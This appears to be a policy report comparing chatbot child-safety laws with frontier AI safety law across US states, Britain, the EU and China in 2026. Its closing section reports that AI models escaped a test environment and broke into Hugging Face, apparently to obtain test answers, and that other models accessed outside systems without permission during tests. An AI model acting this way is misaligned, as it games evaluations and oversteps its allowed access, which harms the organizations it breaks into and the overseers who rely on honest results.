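The Institute for Family Studies accuses the super PAC Leading the Future of trying to block child-safety rules, but the PAC's first named target, Bores, was best known for a frontier safety law. Mitchell says more broadly that the PAC opposes strict AI safeguards, and that it was advertising in Texas and New York, which both had laws requiring them. Groups that fear catastrophe and conservatives who want to protect children have a common opponent, which gives them a reason to cooperate even if they never agree on a bill.

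Their own advertising remains quite different. The Alliance for a Better Future launched with a video of parents testifying to Congress about children they had lost. Its poll, by OnMessage Public Strategies, found that 77% of voters preferred a candidate who protects minors to one who wants no restrictions on AI. A candidate can learn little from this, because hardly anyone runs on having no restrictions.

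ControlAI paid for a YouTube video called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety. Some videos the movement backs avoid the subject of extinction and discuss how fast AI is improving or how existing systems misbehave.

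The movement's most expensive public messages don't feature children, as they probably would if it had simply adopted children as a more popular cause. This is evidence against that suspicion, though some groups do adapt to their audience. The Alliance for Secure AI, for example, launched in 2025 with a six-figure campaign that used different messages for different political groups. The super PACs on the other side also talk about catastrophe, mainly to attack people who warn about it as "doomers" who are holding back American progress.

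### Where the groups' interests part

Age checks divide the groups most directly. A company can't give children special protection unless it knows or guesses which users are children. Bagchi argued that there is "no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive". OpenAI already estimates users' ages and moves anyone it thinks is under 18 into ChatGPT for Teens, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. A legal duty to check ages would therefore cost OpenAI less than it would cost a new competitor, so OpenAI's support for one is less surprising.

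Bans for minors set civil-liberties groups against child-safety groups. On the day he signed Adam's Law, Newsom also signed AB 1709, which bars social media companies from offering "addictive" features such as infinite scroll to users under 16. Steyer called it a major victory. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had urged a veto because it thought the definition was broad enough to keep people under 16 off social media altogether and cut them off from "essential information and experiences" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies can accept safeguards for teenage users more easily than losing those users, and OpenAI praised Adam's Law for preserving teenagers' access to AI tools.

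Privacy groups and many child-safety groups agree on liability. EPIC and Fairplay want families to be able to sue, partly because a state attorney general may lack the staff or money to enforce a law alone. Companies fear frivolous suits. Common Sense Media was willing to give up families' right to sue in exchange for OpenAI's support, which is largely why its allies objected.

The companies are also split. Anthropic supported the California laws on independent oversight that Newsom signed the day before Adam's Law, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). Meta, which stood to lose more from limits on its feeds than from rules on frontier models, objected to AB 1709.

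These differences could hurt frontier safety most in the fight over federal preemption. AI companies have asked Congress to replace several state transparency rules with a single one, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), so they would accept some disclosure duties in return for preemption. EPIC and the Alliance for Secure AI have fought preemption on wider grounds. The Alliance for a Better Future wants Congress to add the strongest possible child safeguards to the White House framework, which would also override many state AI laws. If Congress offered those safeguards and left state child-safety laws alone, the group could accept preemption without giving up any of its announced aims. State frontier laws would then lose one of their better-funded conservative defenders.

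## Which child-safety rules would also reduce catastrophic risk?

Few child-safety rules would also reduce catastrophic risk, because most govern how a chatbot talks to its users, while catastrophic risk depends mainly on what the underlying model can do. Independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection could reduce both kinds of risk, but they are rare in chatbot laws. The most common provisions, such as crisis referrals and reminders that a chatbot isn't human, would do little or nothing to prevent harm from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

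### Rules for products and rules for models

A chatbot consists of a model and what a company adds to it, such as standing instructions, filters that check messages, and settings for different users. A company can make a chatbot much safer for children by changing only these additions. The model keeps all its abilities, and someone who steals its weights gets those abilities without the filters.

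Oregon and Washington enacted chatbot laws in March 2026 that allow companies to comply in this way. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) places its duties on the "operator", meaning whoever controls an AI companion or makes it available to users in the state. If a startup builds a companion on another company's model, the startup is the operator, and the model's developer may have no duties under the law. The law probably doesn't cover a model that only the developer's own staff use.

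Oregon requires chatbot operators to use evidence-based methods to detect suicidal users, refer them to a crisis line, and draw on clinical expertise to decide what to do if they keep expressing suicidal thoughts. If an operator has reason to believe a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, rewarding the child for staying longer, or making the child feel guilty for leaving.

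Governor Bob Ferguson signed Washington's HB 2225 on 24 March, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) considers it more prescriptive than Oregon's law or California's SB 243. The operator must tell every user at the start of a conversation that the chatbot is artificial, and repeat this at least every three hours, or every hour for minors. It must also take reasonable measures against eight manipulative techniques, including excessive praise, encouraging children to keep secrets from their parents, and asking for gifts to maintain the relationship.

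These limits on manipulation are somewhat relevant to loss of control, because an AI system that could manipulate people would be harder to correct or shut down. In *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the Washington State Legislature recognizes that companion chatbots may influence users' beliefs, feelings and behavior. Oregon also requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from misrepresenting their capabilities to minors. But an operator could probably meet these duties by instructing the chatbot to behave differently with children, without finding out whether the model would deceive the engineers who test it.

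### Nine tools compared

The table covers the six types of provision that the Future of Privacy Forum finds in chatbot bills. It also covers audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, which are more typical of frontier safety law.

| Tool | Example | What it governs | Use against catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Washington's hourly notices to minors | Product | None from notices; some from published safety protocols |
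| Age checks | California's Adam's Law | Product | Almost none, since age reveals little about intent |
| Content safety | Oregon's suicide protocol | Mostly the product | Some, because similar filters can detect requests about weapons |
| Professional licensing | Tennessee's ban on advertising AI as a therapist | Advertising | None |
| Data protection | Utah's HB 438 (failed) | Training data and chat records | Little, and deleting records could hide misuse |
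| Liability | Oregon's private right of action | Product | Little, unless the law also covers developers and wider harms |
| Audits | Adam's Law | Product, and the company's testing of it | Considerable, if the audit also covers the model |
| Incident reports | California's SB 53 | Model and its use | Considerable, especially if near misses count |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 53 and Connecticut's SB 5 | Company | Considerable, including for models the public never sees |

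Content safety overlaps somewhat in practice with frontier safety. A company that learns to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent can use many of the same engineers and methods to detect disguised questions about nerve agents. But it would still have to build and test a separate filter for those questions, and neither Oregon nor Washington requires it to do so.

Both states make operators publish their suicide protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous year. Like the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, the published protocols allow outsiders to compare a company's promises with its conduct. The number of referrals is less informative, because a rise could mean that more users were in distress, that detection improved, or that the chatbot started sending too many people to a crisis line.

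Rules about children's data can limit what a company may use to train a model, but they don't exclude dangerous knowledge. A company could respect every child's privacy and still train a model on detailed virology papers. Some chatbot bills would also require companies to delete chat data, which could leave investigators without evidence that someone had used the chatbot to plan an attack.

Oregon's law lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* notes that the law gives the attorney general no power to enforce it. Plaintiffs must have suffered a loss or injury, so nobody could sue over a near miss. In Washington, individuals can sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act, but HB 2225 sets no minimum payment.

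A broader liability law could affect frontier developers more. Senators Hawley and Durbin's proposed AI LEAD Act would let people bring product liability claims when AI systems cause harm. According to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, a developer would have to prove that it had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. Developers might then take more care to prevent cyberattacks as well as suicides.

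Public Knowledge, a consumer group, objects that this would burden open-source developers, who release models for others to adapt and often lack insurance. The objection is a good one for small teams with weak models, but it is less persuasive for the most capable models. Developers can't recall a model after people have downloaded it, so they need a reason to be careful before release. A threshold such as 10^26 training operations could separate the two cases.

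### Tennessee's proposal to punish training

Tennessee considered a rule that applied much more directly to models. As introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) would have made it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or homicide, provide emotional support, act as a companion or simulate a human being. Its definition of training included developing a large language model if the developer knew the model would help teach such a system, so the bill could have made companies liable further up the supply chain than Oregon's law does. A court could also have ordered a company to stop operating the AI and to retrain it.

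Legislators had already removed the felony when Engine, the startup lobby group, described it as law. They rewrote the bill on 23 April 2026 to order only a study, and the governor signed it on 22 May, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2026). TACIR, a state commission, must carry out the study and submit it by 31 January 2027.

An April version of the Tennessee General Assembly's *SB 1700* (2026) would have made developers and deployers publish the results of safety tests. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) reports that legislators turned SB 1700 into a study and that the state's combined bill, HB 1898, did not pass. The only chatbot restriction Tennessee enacted that session was much narrower. It bars anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising it as a qualified mental health professional, and LexBlog (2026) notes that individuals can sue over violations.

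Critics of the felony had a strong case. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) argued that it would criminalize core features of virtually every major chatbot. The felony would also have done little to prevent a catastrophe, because it applied only to a person who *knowingly* trained AI for a prohibited purpose. Developers rarely set out to make a model that can help build weapons. A model can gain that ability from training on ordinary science and code, so a useful rule has to require developers to check for it.

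### What a child-safety audit could contribute

Adam's Law is the first law in the country to require independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). The next table shows how much of a thorough child-safety audit could be reused in a frontier audit. It describes what such audits would need, which may be more than the law guarantees.

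| | Useful for both audits | Also necessary for a frontier audit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Engineers who inspect filters and logs; testers who try to get around safeguards; statisticians | Biologists, chemists, computer-security specialists and people who test autonomous agents |
| Access | The chatbot before release, earlier test results, incident records and employees | The model without its filters, the systems that protect its weights, and models used only inside the company |
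| Standards | Independence, record-keeping and honest reporting of results | Thresholds for dangerous abilities and checks for models that behave differently during tests |

California's new registry and independence standards for AI auditors could support audits for both child safety and catastrophic risk, though the tests themselves would differ more. A child-safety auditor needs to know how often a chatbot fails in realistic conversations. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in one of every 10,000 conversations with a distressed child, an auditor who ran 1,000 independent test conversations would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. The auditor would need to run roughly 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

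This kind of average is less useful to a frontier auditor, because someone seeking help with a weapon can try hundreds of approaches and needs only one to work. The auditor therefore has to search for the worst reply the model can produce. Child-safety auditors need some of this skill too, since teenagers also try to defeat safeguards, but they don't need to judge whether instructions for making a pathogen would work.

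The largest gap is that Adam's Law covers only chatbots a company offers to users, not models that never reach the public. An auditor could approve a chatbot's version for teenagers while the company's researchers used a more capable model without the same restrictions. The audit could also miss theft of model weights, sabotage by an AI agent, or dangerous abilities in a product that isn't a companion chatbot. SB 53's reports on internal use narrow the gap for internal models, but no outsider has to check them.

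### Speech, privacy and useful tools

The most serious legal objection to chatbot rules is that many of them regulate speech. The Future of Privacy Forum says that requiring repeated disclosures could count as compelled speech. Gluck adds that Oregon's limits on simulated romance and emotional dependence may raise First Amendment concerns because they govern the conversation itself. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children* that such laws become harder to defend as they move from regulating pornography towards regulating emotional and intellectual conversation.

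Supporters can reply that the Constitution allows some limits for minors that it doesn't allow for adults. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let Texas enforce age checks on adult websites, according to *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025). Public Knowledge accepts that similar limits on erotic chatbots are probably lawful but opposes broad age restrictions. A rule against rewarding children for longer sessions doesn't forbid any particular idea, so it should also be easier to defend than a rule against chatbots expressing affection.

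Frontier safety law has less of this problem, because testing a model for dangerous abilities or protecting its weights doesn't restrict what the model tells ordinary users. However, trade groups have also attacked disclosure requirements as compelled speech.

How much age checks invade privacy depends on the method. California's 2025 age-check law doesn't require photo ID, unlike more controversial laws in Texas and Utah, according to The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*. Companies therefore collect less sensitive information, but the lighter check is also easier to evade.

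Children who evade the rules may end up with worse products. After Louisiana and other states required age checks for pornography, some users hid their location and others moved to sites that ignored the law, Tech Policy Press reports. Ball expects children to turn to foreign websites hosting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Rules can still protect the many children who keep the default settings. But someone planning a mass attack would be far more determined than a teenager avoiding a homework filter, so safeguards on frontier models have to start before a developer releases the weights.

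Critics also worry that teenagers would lose useful tools. TACIR cites a RAND study in which about one in eight teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or mental health advice. Some of them may have nobody else they are willing to ask. Public Knowledge argues that the GUARD Act's broad definition would keep minors off nearly all AI chatbots and leave companies free to neglect safety for adults. It prefers giving users under 18 a restricted version without the riskiest features.

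### Whether to use the moment for wider rules

Danny Weiss compares the safety tests he wants for chatbots to the tests for children's car seats. Transformer reports that the original version of AB 1064 would have required AI model makers to have their products audited for safety. The bill no longer included that requirement, the part most likely to help with catastrophic risk, when Newsom vetoed it.

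The comparison with car-seat testing suits child safety better than weapons risks. A manufacturer can repeat a standard crash, but a chatbot has no fixed set of replies to inspect. Car-seat testers also don't have to plan for a parent who wants the seat to fail, whereas tests for weapons risks have to account for people trying to defeat the safeguards. Weiss is more convincing when he says that concern for children has brought safety into a debate otherwise focused on winning a race with China.

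Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, favors safety by design. She argues that regulating how companies develop products can cover risks nobody has thought of yet, while rules about particular harms may not. Adults would benefit too, because they are just as vulnerable to a chatbot's flattery. Her argument supports protecting people of every age from manipulation, but it would extend to biological weapons only if the required design process included tests for them.

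The new state laws partly support Miles Brundage's worry about a patchwork. Oregon requires reminders for minors every three hours and Washington every hour, and they use different tests for when a company should treat someone as a minor. But a company can usually follow the stricter rule, and Gluck thinks some may give hourly reminders to everyone. The gaps are a bigger problem, because both states regulated children's conversations in detail but required nothing from frontier developers.

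Leicht's *AI & Child Safety* proposes using concern about children to pass broader federal law on frontier AI. He argues that age gates have failed on every platform forced to adopt them and let companies blame the child, parents or school when something goes wrong. Narrow fixes could also weaken public interest in the larger problem of increasingly persuasive AI by removing the most visible cases. He thinks the opportunity is unusually good because the parties have not yet settled into opposing positions on AI policy.

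He proposes instead that legislators set safety goals and license private organizations to enforce them. He wants to avoid both rules that assume AI will always be a chatbot in an app and tests that companies can easily train a model to pass. But he recommends this system mainly for near-term harms, so it isn't a complete solution for governing catastrophic risk.

Leicht expected companies to support narrow child-safety rules to deflect political pressure. OpenAI's support for Adam's Law partly fits that prediction, but the law also requires audits and risk assessments, which makes it broader than the rules he feared.

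Ball wants a narrower law than Leicht does. He thinks claims such as "AI is harmful for children" are too broad, and links the known tragedies mainly to companion apps and an earlier generation of models, especially OpenAI's GPT-4o. The limited evidence on causation supports his caution. He also argues that lawsuits have already pushed OpenAI towards age detection, parental controls and content limits for minors, and he would accept a simple law requiring other large companies to adopt them. But the lawsuits came only after people had died, and a remedy that comes after the harm would be of little use against a catastrophe.

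Ball also warns in Hyperdimensional that a teenager could soon use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, to break into a school network or a classmate's smart-home devices. This risk connects child safety to catastrophic risk more closely than companion chatbots do. Oregon's law would probably not cover such a tool, because it applies only to systems designed to simulate a relationship and exempts software used solely for productivity or technical assistance. Ball suggests teaching children to use powerful AI responsibly. That could help with a curious 15-year-old, but testing a model's hacking ability before release would also address the risk of adults using it to attack a hospital or a power grid.

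## Did the same shift happen in Britain, the European Union and China?

Britain, the European Union and China all adopted new rules on chatbots or sexual deepfakes in 2026, so interest in these subjects doesn't depend on American courts, governors or state legislatures. They differ much more on catastrophic risk. The EU gained the power to enforce binding duties on frontier developers that summer, while the British government had still not introduced the frontier AI bill it promised in 2024. Of the three, only Britain looks like a possible case of these newer subjects displacing catastrophic risk.

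### Britain's missing AI bill

After Labour won the 2024 election, ministers said they would seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that no such bill had appeared by autumn 2026, under Keir Starmer or his successor as prime minister, Andy Burnham.

The promised frontier bill already had poor prospects in December 2025. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) relays a Politico report that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed there would be no AI bill, and that ministers hoped to deal with AI harms through online safety law. When a member of Parliament asked about the bill in January, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government doesn't speculate about legislation for future sessions (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In May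 the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, announced 37 bills (Osborne Clarke, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), but the frontier bill was not among them.

By September Narayan was minister for AI, and incidents with AI agents over the summer had made the subject more urgent. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September that the government would spend £115 million on AI biosecurity and a team to respond to agent incidents. He also pointed to new security guidance and to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services such as hospitals and power companies to manage cyber threats. He did not name any bill that would put duties on frontier developers.

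Britain relies instead on the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that tests advanced models. Developers cooperate with it voluntarily. It can't make a company hand over a model before release, report an incident or act on a bad result.

### The two Acts of April 2026

Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit on catastrophic risk. It applies to services where users share content with each other, search services and sites that publish pornography. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, explains in *AI chatbots and online regulation* that a chatbot is covered if it fits one of these categories or is part of a service that does. A standalone chatbot can therefore fall outside the Act if it interacts only with its user, doesn't search several websites and doesn't produce pornography.

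The Grok image scandal drew attention to this gap, even though Ofcom could investigate that case. On 16 February 2026 the government said it would make all chatbot providers follow the Act's duties on illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026).

Two Acts followed on 29 April. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) describes the main provisions of the Crime and Policing Act:

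- Platforms must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report, and search services must stop showing it. Anyone who disobeys a formal decision by Ofcom about such an image commits a crime.
- Making, possessing or supplying a tool for sexual deepfakes is a crime, for companies as well as individuals. So is doing the same with a generator of child sexual abuse images.
- A minister can extend the Online Safety Act to AI services, to deal with illegal AI-generated content and with the use of those services to commit certain crimes.

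The offence covering AI generators of child abuse images applies to the models themselves, which is rare in child-safety law. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says it is meant for models optimized to produce such images. Because the offence depends on what someone made or adapted a model to do, it does not require developers of general-purpose models to look for other dangerous abilities.

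The chatbot provision is weaker than the government's February announcement suggested, because it gives a minister a power but doesn't itself impose a duty on companies. In the House of Lords debate of 18 March (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026), Baroness Kidron objected that the amendment didn't define a chatbot. She also said that when a chatbot entraps a child "there is nowhere to turn", since Ofcom has no duty to handle individual complaints and the police don't treat a chatbot as a person.

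Her objection matters most for suicide. Deliberately encouraging suicide is already a crime in England and Wales, but only a person who intends it can commit the offence. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* warns that a chatbot could urge someone towards self-harm without producing anything illegal, in which case rules limited to illegal content wouldn't help. In April, members of Parliament rejected proposals to make developers of harmful chatbots criminally liable (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*).

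The other Act, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, could partly fill this gap. Its relevant part, *Online safety etc*, lets a minister require any specified internet service to keep children out, limit their hours or switch off particular features for them. Unlike the power over AI services, this one covers harm in general. After a public consultation that asked about minimum ages and time limits for chatbots, the minister must use the power, but may do so in whatever way they consider appropriate.

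The government went further on 8 September, the day after Narayan's statement. Lisa Nandy, the cabinet minister responsible for online safety, announced plans for a law requiring technology companies to build protections for children into devices, according to Mondaq's *Children's Online Safety* (2026). She said a ban on social media for children should take effect in spring 2027. The same day, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, was due to present a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The government refused to support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

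### Displacement or separate delays?

The Politico report is the closest thing to direct evidence that online safety displaced catastrophic risk in British AI lawmaking. If ministers planned to handle "AI harms" through online safety law, they were substituting one agenda for the other. "AI harms" could cover both, but the Online Safety Act does very little about a model that helps someone make a weapon.

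But the frontier bill was in trouble long before chatbots became an urgent issue. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration. Kendall's near-confirmation came weeks before the Grok scandal, so the scandal can't have caused it either.

Competition for parliamentary time is also a poor explanation for dropping the frontier bill. Ministers found room for 37 other bills in May, and they added the new chatbot power to a crime bill that was already going through Parliament. By September different ministers were responsible for the two subjects. Online safety probably made the frontier bill easier to drop, because it gave the government something to point to when people asked about AI, but there is little sign that it was the reason.

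Britain's chatbot rules are also incomplete, since they still need secondary legislation. The frontier bill did not get that far because the government was unwilling to start on it.

### The autumn proposals on frontier AI

Ministers began to act on frontier AI in October, using a cybersecurity bill. In a speech accompanying the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

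A week later the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the details would come in secondary legislation. Commentators disagree about the amendment's scope. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Near misses would be reported voluntarily, if at all. Miller runs a company that monitors AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules. But he also reports that when a minister was asked in the Commons for an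 example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to provide one later in writing.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, found in November that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, both of which California's SB 53 addresses. The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could pause dangerous training and block a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

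At the end of November Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He asked companies to be open about risks but did not announce a bill on frontier AI (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). When he took office in July, AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. A cyberattack on the government's welfare department seems to have helped change his mind.

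Britain therefore offers little support for the combination account. The frontier measure closest to becoming law there was part of a bill to protect hospitals and power companies from hackers, and it got that far without being combined with child protection.

### The European Union's additions and retreat

The EU legislated on frontier models before attention turned to chatbots and deepfakes. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

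These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could owe €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

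While these powers were about to start, legislators were weakening another part of the Act. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and legislators had provisionally agreed on it by late May 2026, according to Osborne Clarke. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. The National Law Review gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The package also bans AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

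The EU thus added to its rules on sexual deepfakes and frontier models, but retreated on AI used in important decisions about people. American states retreated from similar rules in 2026. In both places these rules affected employers, banks and many other ordinary businesses, so the rules had far more potential opponents than ones for a few frontier developers or makers of fake nudes. The EU also had a practical problem, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

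The image bans probably did not cause the retreat, because the Commission proposed the delay before the Grok scandal and legislators added the bans afterwards. But the bans may have made the package easier to support, since a member of the European Parliament could vote for weaker duties on employers and tell constituents about stronger protection for children.

The EU has done less about companion chatbots. The AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious, and it bans systems that exploit a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions.

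### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules on "human-like interaction services" took effect on 15 July 2026. They concern AI that imitates a personality and forms an emotional connection with its user. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had published a draft in December 2025. Some details may have changed before the final version, but the draft would have required companies to:

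1. tell users that they are talking to AI, and prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use;
2. offer a special mode for minors, and get a guardian's consent before giving them emotional companionship;
3. have a human take over the conversation if a user talks explicitly of suicide, and contact a guardian or emergency contact;
4. undergo a security assessment if the service has at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

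The Chinese draft's duty on suicide went further than the crisis referrals in most American bills. It might save more lives, but it also requires companies to monitor intimate conversations closely, in a country where the state has wide access to company data.

These rules add to general ones for AI services. Since August 2023, public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have needed a security assessment and a filing with the same regulator. China therefore checks models before the public can use them, as SB 1047's supporters wanted, but mostly for political and other prohibited content rather than catastrophic risks. A national AI safety framework, updated in 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to build weapons, but companies have no legal duty to follow it.

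Nothing in this sequence suggests that the companion rules displaced rules on catastrophic risk. The evidence is limited, though, because Chinese regulators don't publish abandoned drafts, so a proposal dropped for lack of staff or interest would leave no public record.

### Comparison by jurisdiction

| | New law on chatbots, children or sexual deepfakes | Frontier safety law | Which came first |
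|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Two Acts, April 2026; chatbot duties still need regulations | None; voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | Child safety |
| European Union | Bans on AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, from December 2026 | AI Act duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Frontier law |
| China | Rules on human-like AI, July 2026 | No binding law specifically on catastrophic risk; general AI rules since 2023 | General AI rules, then companions |
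| California | SB 243, signed October 2025 | SB 53, signed September 2025 | Frontier law, by two weeks |

American institutions explain what form American child-safety laws took better than they explain why the laws were passed. Lawsuits by families helped determine what state bills required, but Britain and China wrote rules on chatbots without a comparable wave of suits. Legislators and regulators abroad could also respond to news of Sewell Setzer's death or the Grok images without waiting for a local case.

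Timing may explain more of the difference in frontier AI law. The EU settled its duties for frontier developers in late 2023 and early 2024, when catastrophic risk was still prominent, and those duties survived a revision that postponed other parts of the AI Act. In Britain, by contrast, the ministers' promise could lapse without any action on their part.

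## Did the AI incidents of summer 2026 bring catastrophic risk back?

The incidents made catastrophic risk a leading subject in Washington again, but frontier safety law had begun to recover before they happened. From July to September 2026, AI companies disclosed that their systems had accessed outside computers without permission. By early December, the disclosures had led to a Senate investigation and a new House caucus, but not to a federal statute. Meanwhile, states kept strengthening their child-safety laws.

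### The disclosures and the pauses

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that Hugging Face had found and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. According to Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations during cybersecurity tests.

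In September OpenAI added that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that OpenAI said the models saw only public information and did not compromise the sites.

These near misses could have been focusing events, but American politicians disagreed about whether to treat them as a warning. Ten members of the House called the incidents "warning shots", while President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

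The companies also paused some of their work. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased research model involved in the July break-in. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk training. In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models and delayed the launch of its newest one, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

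The companies largely decided for themselves when to stop and when to resume. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the July incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI had promised to pause development at that threshold until it had better controls. By the end of July, it had not confirmed that the incident met the threshold. California's SB 53 can give such promises some legal force, but the company still judges whether it has crossed its own threshold.

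The pauses could support either side of the debate over regulation. A company that delays a product gives up money, which makes its warnings more believable. But opponents of regulation can cite the pauses as proof that companies will stop when they need to.

### The response in Washington

Most of the responses had no power to make a company do anything.

| Date in 2026 | Response | What it could make companies do |
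|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | Possibly produce documents or testify |
| Mid-September | Letter from ten House members to their leaders | Nothing |
| 29 September | White House accord with technology companies | Nothing, since it is voluntary |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms a probe of AI companies | Hand over information, and pay penalties for proven violations |
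| 19 November | House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Nothing |

The employees' letter had 1,134 signatures when it came out, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

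The letter's signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, under rules that would bind every company at once. They did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why: AI leaders were coming to agree that a slowdown might be necessary, but no company could slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. The signatures are good evidence that people inside these companies were worried, but weaker evidence that the companies would accept a particular law, since the letter named none.

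Hawley's investigation is relevant to the persistence account because in it he returned from companion chatbots to the dangers of advanced AI. He may have taken up child safety only as a substitute, then quickly gone back to the original subject once an event made that possible. But it is at least as likely that he cared about both throughout.

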